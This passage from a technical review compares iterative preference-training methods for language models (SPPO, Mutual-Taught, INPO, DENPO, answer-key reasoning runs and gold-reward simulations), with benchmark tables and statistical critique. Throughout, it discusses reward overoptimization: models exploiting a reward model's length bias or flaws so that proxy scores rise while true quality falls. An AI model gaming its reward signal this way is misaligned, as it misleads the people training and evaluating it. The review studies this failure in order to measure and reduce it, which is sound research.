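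The choice of judge mattered about as much as whether training was offline or iterative. The team repeated the run twice, once with a length penalty on the reward and once with UltraRM, an older 13-billion-parameter reward model whose scores favour long answers more strongly.

| Training judge | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward model | 31.3% | 29.1% | 656 |
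| Own reward model with length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1% | 382 |
| UltraRM 13B | 20.7% | 24.3% | 745 |

The length penalty raised the score by 6.8 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 7.0 on the other, which has no length correction. Dong and colleagues report that they could reach 44.84% on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7% on Arena-Hard, but scores on academic tests then dropped sharply. They released the model with lower scores on these two benchmarks after people compared answers to some randomly chosen prompts.

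### Training towards an equilibrium of self-play

People sometimes prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model of this kind can't represent such circular preferences because it gives each answer a single score. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces SPPO, a method that drops the single score and treats training as a game.

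Each player is a language model whose payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer to the other player's. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own. Because this game is symmetric, it has an equilibrium in which both players use the same model. That model wins half the time against itself, so no other model can beat it more than half the time. In the circular example, the equilibrium model gives A, B and C with probability one third each, since a model that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) contrasts this with training a model to beat one fixed opponent, where a third model could still beat the winner.

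SPPO approaches the equilibrium by self-play. In each round the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge estimates how often each one would beat the model's other answers. The loss for an answer is

(log-probability change − (win rate − ½)/β)²

where the change is relative to the previous round's model. Suppose β = 0.1. An answer with a win rate of 0.8 has a target of 3, which makes it about 20 times as probable. An answer with a win rate of 0.5 should stay where it was, and one with 0.2 should become 20 times less probable. SPPO thus sets a target for each answer separately, while DPO acts only on the gap between two answers.

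Wu and colleagues trained models with SPPO, using PairRM as the judge and about 60,000 prompts. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 28.53% for Mistral 7B Instruct and from 22.9% to 38.77% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They also report that models trained with iterative DPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks as they were optimized for PairRM's score, while SPPO's gains were consistent.

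Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later found in *S-SPPO* that SPPO's Arena-Hard score on Llama 3 fell from 31.0% to 29.8% over the rounds. A drop of 1.2 points on 500 prompts could be noise, but they also identify a plausible cause. PairRM often gives a near-certain win to one of two answers that mean almost the same thing, and SPPO's loss then pushes for a large change in probability despite the small difference in meaning.

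The remedy uses a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar the two answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The more similar they are, the closer the win rate is moved to one half. If the judge gives a win rate of 0.95 and the similarity is 0.9, the corrected win rate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.545. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. With both changes, Llama 3 8B reached 47.46% on AlpacaEval 2. The correction removes exaggerated confidence, but it cannot correct cases where the judge confidently prefers the worse of two quite different answers.

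### Retraining the judge between rounds

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, tried to stop the judge from falling behind. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and the 8-billion-parameter reward model from *RLHF Workflow*, and alternated between two steps:

1. The language model writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the language model on the resulting pairs.
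2. The models from before and after that update each answer a separate set of prompts. The reward model then trains on these pairs, with the newer model's answer as the chosen one.

The second step needs no new human labels, but it assumes that the update improved the answers. If the language model has instead learned to exploit the reward model, the new pairs will train the reward model to score the exploiting answers higher. As a safeguard, the team discarded pairs in which the current reward model scored the newer answer much lower than the older one. This filter catches only failures that the reward model already scores low. The team also mixed in pairs from the first round. Without the before-and-after pairs, the language model's AlpacaEval 2 score was 6.3 points lower.

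The paper compares Mutual-Taught with iterative DPO and SPPO, both of which keep the original reward model frozen. Mutual-Taught ran for two rounds because it reserved a third of the prompts for retraining its reward model.

| | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: Mutual-Taught | 23.1% | 38.4% | 54.1% | – |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: iterative DPO | 23.1% | 33.6% | 43.4% | 47.2% |
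| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: SPPO | 23.1% | 39.4% | 41.0% | 46.4% |
| Arena-Hard: Mutual-Taught | 20.6% | 33.9% | 38.4% | – |
| Arena-Hard: iterative DPO | 20.6% | 30.3% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| Arena-Hard: SPPO | 20.6% | 30.6% | 34.4% | 33.6% |

A rerun of the self-judging method from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reached 37.5% on AlpacaEval 2 in three rounds. Both methods with a frozen outside judge finished about nine points higher, so the outside judge gave the stronger signal on this model.

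Retraining the reward model can explain at most part of Mutual-Taught's lead over iterative DPO. Both methods ran DPO against the same reward model in the first round, yet Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2. The lead grew to 10.7 points in the second round. Mutual-Taught also used a higher learning rate and picked its best checkpoint on a validation set. Shi and colleagues had lowered the learning rate for iterative DPO because its scores fell in the last round at a higher setting.

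There is better evidence that the reward model itself improved. The team trained a different language model, Mistral 7B Instruct, for one round with each version of the reward model. Mistral's AlpacaEval 2 score was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two. The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because of gains on reasoning questions. These tests still rely on GPT-4's verdicts or fixed labels. Simulations with a known gold reward can check more directly whether retraining prevents overoptimization.

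Retraining did not remove the limit on the number of rounds. Shi and colleagues split the 40,000 prompts from the two rounds across four smaller ones, which scored 34.7%, 41.0%, 44.9% and 40.3% on AlpacaEval 2. The reward model still scored the fourth-round answers higher than the third-round ones on 57.7% of validation prompts, even though the benchmark score fell by 4.6 points, a pattern that overoptimization would produce. The team's rule was to stop when this rate dropped below 60%, so it kept the third model. All four scores were below the 54.1% reached after two larger rounds on the same prompts.

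### How often the answers need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues found little difference on AlpacaEval 2 between refreshing every ten steps and fully online training. On Arena-Hard, whether refreshing every ten steps was often enough depended on the benchmark judge. With GPT-4 as judge, offline DPO scored 39.4%, refreshing every ten steps 61.1% and fully online training 62.8%. With GPT-4o, the scores were 38.2%, 43.0% and 50.4%. Refreshing every five steps scored 49.8% with GPT-4o, about the same as fully online training.

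Refreshing every 100 steps worked well in mathematics but made training on chat prompts too unstable to include in the comparison. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, which 32 steps covered, so 100 steps meant about three passes over the same pairs. The full offline run of 1,500 steps could make about 47 passes, which may be why offline training lost by such a wide margin. Shi and colleagues used far more prompts and a single pass, and their offline DPO with the same frozen judge reached 44.3% on AlpacaEval 2, only 2.9 points behind three rounds of iterative DPO.

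Periodic refreshing has a practical advantage over fully online training. The answer-writing model does not change between refreshes, so separate machines can write many answers in parallel without waiting for each training step.

The chat runs also had side effects that the frozen reward model did not penalise. Answers grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so Lanchantin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward. Fully online training on chat prompts reduced accuracy on the 500 competition mathematics problems from 47.4% to 35.0%. Accuracy was 57.3% when the team trained on both chat and mathematics and used a program to check the mathematical answers.

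### Three Nash-seeking and exploratory methods, three runs each

From the published figures, the results so far appear to come from a single training run per setting. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, trained each configuration three times from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each run had three rounds of 20,000 prompts, and a frozen 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied the preferences. The three methods tested differ in which answers they compare and in how they keep the model from moving too far.

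XPO keeps the DPO loss and the single-score assumption. It samples answers from both the current model and the seed model, and adds a term that lowers the probability of the seed model's answers. This leaves more probability for answers the seed model rarely produced.

INPO, like SPPO, aims at a Nash equilibrium. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced it, presents it as easier to run because it needs only the winner of each comparison, not an estimated win rate for every answer. Its loss sets a target for the gap between two answers' log-probabilities. The target is a weighted average of the gap under the seed model and the gap under the previous round's model, plus a bonus for the winner. A setting called the step size determines how large the bonus is. Because the target includes the seed model's gap, INPO pulls the model back towards the seed in every round, unlike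 iterative DPO with a reset. At the default settings of Nan and colleagues, the seed model has a weight of one third. If the winner's log-probability is 2 higher than the loser's under the seed model and 5 higher under the previous round's model, the average is 2/3 + 10/3 = 4, before the bonus.

DENPO changes INPO in two ways. First, it adds a term that rewards the model for keeping its own recent answers probable, which limits the damage from large steps. Second, it trains another model, the explorer, to favour whichever answers the main model's latest update made more probable. In each round, the main model and the explorer each write a candidate, and the judge compares both with the same four answers from the current model. The explorer is meant to supply good answers that the main model would rarely write.

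The table gives the mean score after three rounds, with the standard deviation across the three runs in parentheses. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and GPT-4o-mini judged the last two columns. The seed model scored 36.4% on Arena-Hard here but 20.6% in earlier studies with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so these scores are not comparable with the ones in those studies.

| | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o-mini judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
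|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 34.83% | 28.61% | 6.64 | 36.40% |
| XPO | 47.06% (1.46) | 40.75% (0.59) | 6.91 (0.05) | 45.33% (2.57) |
| INPO, default step | 53.69% (0.38) | 45.81% (0.52) | 6.99 (0.05) | 50.83% (1.85) |
| INPO, eight times the step | 30.24% (2.40) | 26.77% (1.62) | 5.38 (0.35) | 17.67% (5.39) |
| DENPO, default step | 52.03% (1.34) | 44.29% (0.84) | 6.93 (0.07) | 50.70% (2.08) |
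| DENPO, eight times the step | 58.33% (1.00) | 47.93% (1.49) | 7.04 (0.09) | 55.10% (2.17) |

DENPO had no advantage over INPO at the default step size, but it tolerated larger steps. At eight times the default, INPO scored below the seed model on all four measures in every run, while DENPO got its best scores. Nan and colleagues tried four step sizes for each method and compared the methods at their best step sizes, which they chose using the same benchmarks. This slightly inflates both methods' scores. DENPO's best step size was also the largest they tried, so an even larger one may work better.

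DENPO with the large step finished 4.27 points ahead of INPO on Arena-Hard, but with three runs of each method, a 95% interval for the lead extends from about −0.3 to 8.9 points. The evidence for a lead is much firmer on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, where DENPO led by 4.64 points and the runs varied less. The 0.05 difference on MT-Bench is within the noise.

The scores did not rise steadily. XPO's two AlpacaEval 2 scores dropped in the second round and recovered in the third. DENPO trailed INPO on AlpacaEval 2 after the first round and overtook it in the second. The mean scores in the last two rounds were:

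| | INPO, round 2 | INPO, round 3 | DENPO, round 2 | DENPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o-mini judge | 51.82% | 53.69% | 56.22% | 58.33% |
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | 45.19% | 45.81% | 46.92% | 47.93% |
| MT-Bench | 6.98 | 6.99 | 7.03 | 7.04 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.37% | 50.83% | 53.03% | 55.10% |

DENPO led INPO on Arena-Hard by only 0.66 points after the second round. In the third, DENPO gained 2.07 points and INPO lost 1.54, but both changes were smaller than the standard deviation between runs. INPO may therefore have declined or only plateaued. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose in the same round, which makes a general decline less likely.

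A single run can give the wrong impression of how scores change over rounds. In the first DENPO run, the AlpacaEval 2 score with GPT-4o-mini as judge rose from 57.40% in round 2 to 57.88% in round 3, which looks like a plateau. The mean over three runs rose by 2.11 points, so the other two runs gained more on average. The first XPO run finished at 42.6% on Arena-Hard, 2.7 points below the three-run mean, so judging by that run alone would underestimate the method.

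Repeated runs also show how much a model's score might change if it were trained again, which ordinary error bars miss. The intervals in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, for example, express only the uncertainty from scoring one finished model on a limited set of prompts. In the study by Nan and colleagues, final Arena-Hard scores typically varied by about two points between runs, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of nearly three points. SPPO's 0.8-point fall on Arena-Hard in the experiments by Shi and colleagues is well within that range, as are several of the small gains in other studies.

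Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Each round of a run builds on the previous one, so the spread of final scores may overstate the uncertainty about the change from one round to the next. The paper reports means and standard deviations by round, which don't show how many runs scored lower in the third round than in the second.

The clearest decline came from a longer run. A round of DENPO takes about 16 GPU-hours and a round of INPO about 7, so Nan and colleagues continued the best INPO variant from the first set of runs to six rounds to match DENPO's computing time. Its Arena-Hard score ended at 33.8%, below the seed model's 36.4% and 18 points below its own peak. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from a peak of 54.04% to 45.56%. One run is enough to establish a fall this large, but not how typical it is.

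Overoptimization of the frozen reward model could explain the decline, but the paper does not report whether the reward kept rising in those rounds. Repeated prompts could also explain it. Six rounds of 20,000 prompts require 120,000, but UltraFeedback, their source, has only about 60,000, so some must have been reused. Reused prompts were also the suspected cause of the third-round drop in the DICE experiments. Nan and colleagues stopped DENPO after three rounds, before any comparable decline could appear.

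## Runs scored by checkable answers

Training on questions with known answers largely rules out one suspected cause of the declines described so far, overoptimization of a frozen reward model. A program checks the final answer against a key in mathematics and multiple choice, and runs the model's code on test cases in coding. The same check builds the preference pairs, with correct answers as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected, and scores the finished model on held-out questions. Longer or more polished answers get no extra credit, and the key stays valid however far the model moves from the seed model, so a biased judge would not explain gains that still shrink from round to round.

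The margin of error for accuracy is also easy to calculate. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, has about 1,300 test questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of just over one percentage point. MATH, a set of competition problems, has 5,000, so a score near 20% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. These figures do not include variation between training runs.

### Large first rounds and small last ones

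*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* started from Llama 2 70B Chat and trained it separately on GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. In each GSM8K round, the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and a program sorted them into correct and incorrect. Each problem yielded up to ten pairs, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000 pairs a round. The reference model was reset each round.

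The loss adds to DPO the term that keeps chosen solutions from losing probability:

loss = DPO loss + α × (−log-probability of the chosen solution / its length in tokens)

The team set α to 1. For a chosen solution with 200 tokens and a log-probability of −60, the added term is 0.30, and it would rise to 0.50 if training pushed the log-probability down to −100. On GSM8K, one round with the added term reached 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. Supervised training on the correct solutions alone reached only 65.2%, possibly because it also made the incorrect solutions more probable. On MATH, plain DPO scored 12.4%, no better than the seed model.

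| Accuracy | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

The gains on GSM8K were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points in rounds one to four. Gains also shrank every round on the other two tasks, and the first round produced between 63% and 79% of the total gain on each task. The fourth GSM8K round added less than half a standard error, which makes it a plateau.

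Generating new answers for a second round helped more than adding pairs to the first. Two ordinary rounds reached 78.0% accuracy on GSM8K, while a single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%.

The seed model also did much better with majority voting, which takes the most common answer among 32 samples. Voting gave the right answer on 70.7% of GSM8K problems, 82.9% of ARC questions and 18.8% of MATH problems, close to what the round 1 model achieved with one answer. This suggests that much of the first round's gain came from making the model more likely to give the answer it already gave most often. Over the full run, training did more than that, since voting accuracy on GSM8K also rose, to 88.7% after round 4.

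### Three models on four datasets

A wider comparison found a similar plateau. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge) and MBPP (short Python tasks). Every run began with supervised training on the dataset's own solutions. The model then wrote 50 answers to each training problem, a check against the known answer sorted them, and the next training step used the result. The researchers compared three ways of training:

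- Iterative SFT trains on the correct answers only.
- Iterative DPO trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers.
- The alternating method switches between the two from one cycle to the next.

Accuracy generally rose under all three methods. On GSM8K, Llama 2's best result was 53.9%, up from 41.6% after the supervised warm-up. Mistral rose from 61.8% to 72.8% and Llama 3 from 66.4% to 73.3%. Gains on MBPP were at most 4.6 points, and some were under one point, which is well within the noise for 500 test problems.

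The paper reports that accuracy flattens or dips slightly after four to five iterations. It counts the warm-up as iteration 1, so the plateau comes after three or four cycles of training on the model's own answers. The runs ended at the fifth iteration, so they don't show whether accuracy would have kept falling.

### Whether the model solves harder problems

Wu and colleagues then asked what lay behind the higher accuracy, using the Mistral runs for three tests.

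For the first test, Wu and colleagues took problems that the model got wrong after the warm-up but solved after a later iteration, and let the warm-up model try each one up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them at least once. In one GSM8K example, about how many grams of crisps fit a calorie target, the model's preferred answer in the first two iterations was 1,050. The correct answer, 48, already appeared among its samples and later became the preferred answer. They conclude that the iterations mostly teach the model to select correct answers it could already produce.

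The test does not support so strong a conclusion. On five-option questions, 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right letter, so the CommonsenseQA result is not evidence for it. In mathematics, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Turning such a rare success into a reliable answer is an improvement for anyone who asks only once.

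Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for the selection account in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B for one round on MATH problems, choosing the pairs with a reward model that scores each reasoning step. On 500 MATH test problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 64.2% to 75.8%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 87.8% to 88.8%. Training made the model much more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, but hardly increased the range of problems it could solve.

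The second test measured variety among 50 sampled answers per problem, using the share of distinct word sequences, the average difference in meaning between answers according to a sentence-embedding model, and, for GSM8K, the share of distinct equations. All three fell over the iterations, for both correct and incorrect answers. Iterative DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than iterative SFT.

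Some loss of variety comes directly from improvement, because a model that reaches the right answer more often produces fewer different answers. But correct solutions also became more alike, so the model was losing alternative methods as well as mistakes. The next round therefore has fewer alternatives to rank.

The third test measured transfer to harder material. The models trained on GSM8K and then took the algebra part of MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and the alternating method lowered overall accuracy. Iterative DPO raised it, but the gap between easy and hard problems widened. The paper measures that gap as

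(accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1

Wu and colleagues infer that iterative DPO improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. The measure alone cannot establish this, because the gap can widen even when the model improves on both. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on level 1 and from 10% to 12% on level 5, the gap would widen from 0.75 to 0.80.

A single larger run supports two of the three findings. When Llama 2 70B was trained on GSM8K with the alternating method, its accuracy peaked and then declined after the fourth iteration. The warm-up model could again solve most of the problems gained in later iterations through repeated sampling, and variety fell. Transfer to MATH improved instead of worsening, so the harm to transfer may be specific to small models.

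### A decline on untrained questions

In *TIMO* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), extra rounds also did the clearest damage outside the training questions. Timo is a Llama 2 model that specializes in questions about time, and this experiment used a version with 7 billion parameters. The team first trained it on 100,000 mathematical examples. The model then wrote five answers to each of 35,655 questions, and the team checked them against the known answers. The model also scored its own answers on a five-point rubric. Each preference pair consisted of the top-scoring correct answer and the top-scoring incorrect one.

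The pairs came only from 19 tasks that need no calculation, such as judging what probably caused an event, but the team also tested 19 tasks that do need it, such as adding hours to a clock time.

| Accuracy | Tasks with calculation (not in the pairs) | Tasks without calculation (in the pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 63.9% | 81.5% |
| Round 2 | 62.1% | 80.9% |
| Round 3 | 57.8% | 80.1% |

With 1,900 test questions in each group, the standard error is about one point, so the 6.1-point fall on untrained tasks is well beyond sampling noise, but the 1.4-point fall on trained tasks might not be. Su and colleagues suggest that one round was enough for their method and that excessive training then hurt performance. By default they made nine passes over the pairs, while many iterative designs make one, so each of their rounds may have amounted to several ordinary ones. The answer key could not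 prevent the decline because it covered only the questions in the training set.

### Choosing a method by answer coverage

In *Progress or Regress?* no training method was best in every case. To predict which would be best, Wu and colleagues proposed correct answer coverage, the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct after the warm-up, averaged over problems. If the model gets 25 of 50 answers right on one problem and 5 of 50 on another, its coverage is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. Their rule is to use iterative SFT when coverage is 0.5 or less, and iterative DPO or the alternating method when it is higher.

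| Model and dataset | Coverage | Iterative SFT | Iterative DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.828 | 72.2% | 73.4% | **74.1%** |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 0.398 | **53.9%** | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH | 0.167 | **8.1%** | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, MBPP | 0.539 | 21.4% | **23.6%** | 22.0% |
| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.875 | 77.8% | **79.9%** | 79.6% |
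| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.627 | 68.9% | 71.0% | **72.8%** |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 0.143 | 15.4% | 15.3% | **17.6%** |
| Mistral 7B, MBPP | 0.629 | 35.8% | **37.0%** | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.825 | 78.1% | 79.0% | **80.5%** |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.802 | 69.1% | 71.0% | **73.3%** |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 0.281 | **18.7%** | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | 0.545 | 44.8% | **46.4%** | 45.6% |

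The percentages are each method's best accuracy over the iterations. The rule fits 11 of the 12 cases and fails for Mistral on MATH, where coverage is the lowest in the table and the alternating method still won by more than two points. Several of the other cases support the rule only weakly, because the three methods are within about two points of each other on MBPP, a difference no larger than the noise. The researchers also chose the 0.5 threshold after seeing these results.

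The coverage figures are also hard to reconcile with the accuracies. Llama 2 has a coverage of 0.539 on MBPP, yet after the warm-up its most probable answer was correct on only 19.0% of the test tasks. The main text defines coverage on test problems, but a passage in the appendix refers to the training set, which the warm-up had already used to train the model. Measuring coverage on training problems would explain the difference. Wu and colleagues call the rule preliminary and say it needs further experiments.

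### How usable problems run out

A problem yields a preference pair only if the model's answers include both a correct and an incorrect one. If the model solves a problem with probability p and writes N answers, the chance of getting both kinds is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

With ten answers, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect one, as a pair requires, is 99.8% for a problem that the model solves half the time. It drops to 40% for a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, and to about 10% for one that it solves 99% or 1% of the time. As the model improves, more problems become too easy to yield pairs, and problems that it never solves yield none.

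The ARC run in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* trained on the same questions in every round, and the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then to 5,000. The last drop came even though the team had raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable answers more frequent, to get more mistakes. Gains also shrank in the GSM8K and MATH runs, which kept their supply of pairs, so a shortage of pairs cannot be the whole cause.

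Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, make the same diagnosis and test a remedy that does not need a human answer key. In mathematics, the key can be either the answer from a stronger model, GPT-4o, or the most common answer among the model's own samples. For code, a language model writes test inputs, several candidate programs run on them, and the most common output becomes the expected one.

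The researchers trained two models on mathematics in this way. Both began with supervised training and one round of preference training that used GPT-4o's answers as the answer key. Later rounds used majority answers instead. Llama 3.1 8B received about 160,000 new problems in each later round, while Mathstral 7B, which specializes in mathematics, reused the same 300,000.

| Accuracy on MATH | Llama 3.1 8B, new problems | Mathstral 7B, same problems |
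|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 53.8% | 61.4% |
| Round 1 (GPT-4o's answers) | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Round 2 (majority answers) | 55.9% | 67.8% |
| Round 3 | 56.6% | 68.6% |
| Round 4 | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| Round 5 | 57.4% | – |
| Round 6 | 57.8% | – |

Mathstral stopped improving on MATH in its fourth round, while Llama was still improving in its sixth. Llama gained only 0.4 to 0.9 points per round from round 2 onwards, and any one of these gains could be noise. The total gain of 2.8 points is clearer evidence of improvement, and accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.0 points over the same rounds. New problems therefore seem to prolong the gains, but the gains remain much smaller than the 70B model's first-round jumps.

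The comparison is also uncontrolled because the two models had different starting points and problems, and Mathstral may have had less to gain. Jiao and colleagues could not give Mathstral the same new problems because it had already learned from that collection and did not improve on it. New problems help only if the model has not seen them, and the researchers note that good ones are scarce, especially for coding.

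They also attribute the plateau to the quality of the generated keys. In their coding experiment, 62.7% of generated test cases agreed with a correct reference program in the first round, and 66.8% did in both the second and third. Once the keys stop improving, the model cannot find more correct answers in a fixed set of problems.

The same study offers some evidence that the rounds do more than improve selection. The researchers collected 1,580 MATH test problems that Mathstral, after supervised training, got wrong even by majority vote among 16 samples. On these problems, single-answer accuracy rose from 19.6% to 23.6% after the first round, then to 24.6% and 26.7%. The later models were not simply giving the earlier model's most common answer, because that answer was wrong. They may still have been favoring correct answers that the earlier model gave less often.

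Tu and colleagues also tried to keep a supply of mistakes to train on over many rounds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B for six rounds on 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, judging responses only by an answer key. Performance had nearly converged after three rounds, so they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for rounds 4 and 5 and to 1.2 for round 6. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2% over the six rounds. Two other projects reached 48.8% and 47.7% using reinforcement learning on the same amount of data, but with more computing power.

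Tu and colleagues credit the higher temperature with additional gains in the later rounds, but they do not compare the run with one at a constant temperature. Training against mistakes that appear only at high temperature also changes little, because the model would seldom make them in normal use.

In a separate run, they retrained the reward model every round on fresh labels from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B as the starting model, the average score on four mathematics datasets rose from 56.7 to 62.7, then 64.0, then 65.8 over three rounds. The third round's gain was larger than the second's, but 1.4 of its 1.8 points came from a single dataset, Minerva Math, and one of the other three scores fell.

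Gains also depend on the seed model. In the one-round experiments, the best result for Qwen2.5 7B was 7.3 points above its starting average, while Llama 3.1 8B gained at most 1.1 points.

### What an answer key misses

An answer key checks only a solution's final answer. A random guess on a question with four options is right 25% of the time. If a model solves 60% of such questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 70% right, and one in seven of its correct answers comes from a guess. These lucky guesses become chosen examples despite their faulty reasoning.

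Coding has a similar weakness, because a wrong program can pass a short list of tests. Jiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on APPS, a set of programming problems with about five official tests per training problem. Training with those tests raised accuracy from 15.4% to 16.9%. Training with about ten generated tests per problem raised it to 17.4%, even though more than a third of the generated tests were wrong. When they reduced the number of generated tests to match the official tests, accuracy fell to 14.8%.

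In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked beyond the final answer by having the model judge each step of its own solutions, because ordinary self-rewarding had brought little or no gain in mathematics. A supervised warm-up taught the model to write solutions in numbered steps and to compare two candidate steps, using comparison examples from a separate reward model and OpenAI's o1. In training, the model wrote six candidates for the next step and compared each with the other five. The candidate with the most wins became the chosen step, the one with the fewest became the rejected step, and the solution continued from the chosen step. If all candidates tied, the method went back one step.

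The team ran three rounds on Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters and compared the results with ordinary self-rewarding, in which the model grades whole answers. In these runs, the team used the answer key only for testing.

| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | 7B, judging steps | 7B, judging whole answers | 72B, judging steps | 72B, judging whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
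| After warm-up | 51.3% | 51.9% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Round 1 | 53.8% | 50.2% | 59.4% | 58.7% |
| Round 2 | 54.2% | 51.1% | 59.3% | 58.5% |
| Round 3 | 55.7% | 53.1% | 60.6% | 55.8% |

These averages weight each benchmark equally, though AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and AMC 2023 only 40. The 72B model that judged whole answers appeared to decline from 58.5% to 55.8% in the last round, but the drop comes entirely from six questions on those two tests. Eight questions also account for 3.8 of the 4.7 points that the 72B model gained by judging steps.

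MATH is a larger benchmark, so it gives a steadier comparison. The 7B model that judged steps scored 69.5% after the warm-up, then 69.7%, 72.2% and 73.3% over three rounds, while the one that judged whole answers rose from 69.0% to 70.2%. The 72B models hardly improved on MATH with either method. The 7B model that judged steps was still improving in the third round, but Zhang and colleagues used 400 questions in the first round, 800 in the second and 1,200 in the third, and this increase may have sustained the gains.

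Accuracy is also a narrow goal. Two correct solutions earn the same score even if one explains the method clearly and the other is barely readable, and requests for advice or a letter have no answer key. A plateau in these runs is good evidence that the loop can stall without a biased judge, but higher accuracy does not show that the answers became more helpful. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* leaves open how its method would perform on general instructions, where no single answer is clearly best.

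## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so some researchers use a large reward model to simulate human raters. They treat its scores as the true reward, called the gold reward, and track them while training the language model against a weaker reward signal.

### A large reward model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues train a small proxy model on the gold model's choices between answers, then train the language model against the proxy alone. Scoring the same answers with both models shows overoptimization directly. If the proxy score rises by 2 points and the gold score by 0.5 on the same scale, three quarters of the apparent gain is false.

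Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs, while the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model is deliberately larger, which according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Larger language models and proxies therefore need a stronger gold model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter gold model for language models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, but GPT-4.1 Nano for models of about 3 billion.

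These studies measure how far training has moved a model by its KL divergence from the starting model. For each answer the trained model writes, researchers take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over answers. The Anthropic run with a typical ratio of e^25 had a divergence of about 25 units, called nats. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the gold reward by

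gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where a sets how steeply quality rises at first and b how quickly further training erodes the gain.

The formula also predicts the gain from repeated training with a freshly trained proxy in each round. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gain is the gain from a single round of distance d plus b × d × log k. Splitting one round into two adds 0.69 × b × d, a third round adds another 0.41 × b × d, and a fourth adds 0.29 × b × d. Each extra round therefore adds less, even under these favourable assumptions. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became very short, and they left the experiment to others.

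### Four rounds with fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran it with a language model of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 or 160 million and a gold model of 7 billion. Each of their four rounds had three steps:

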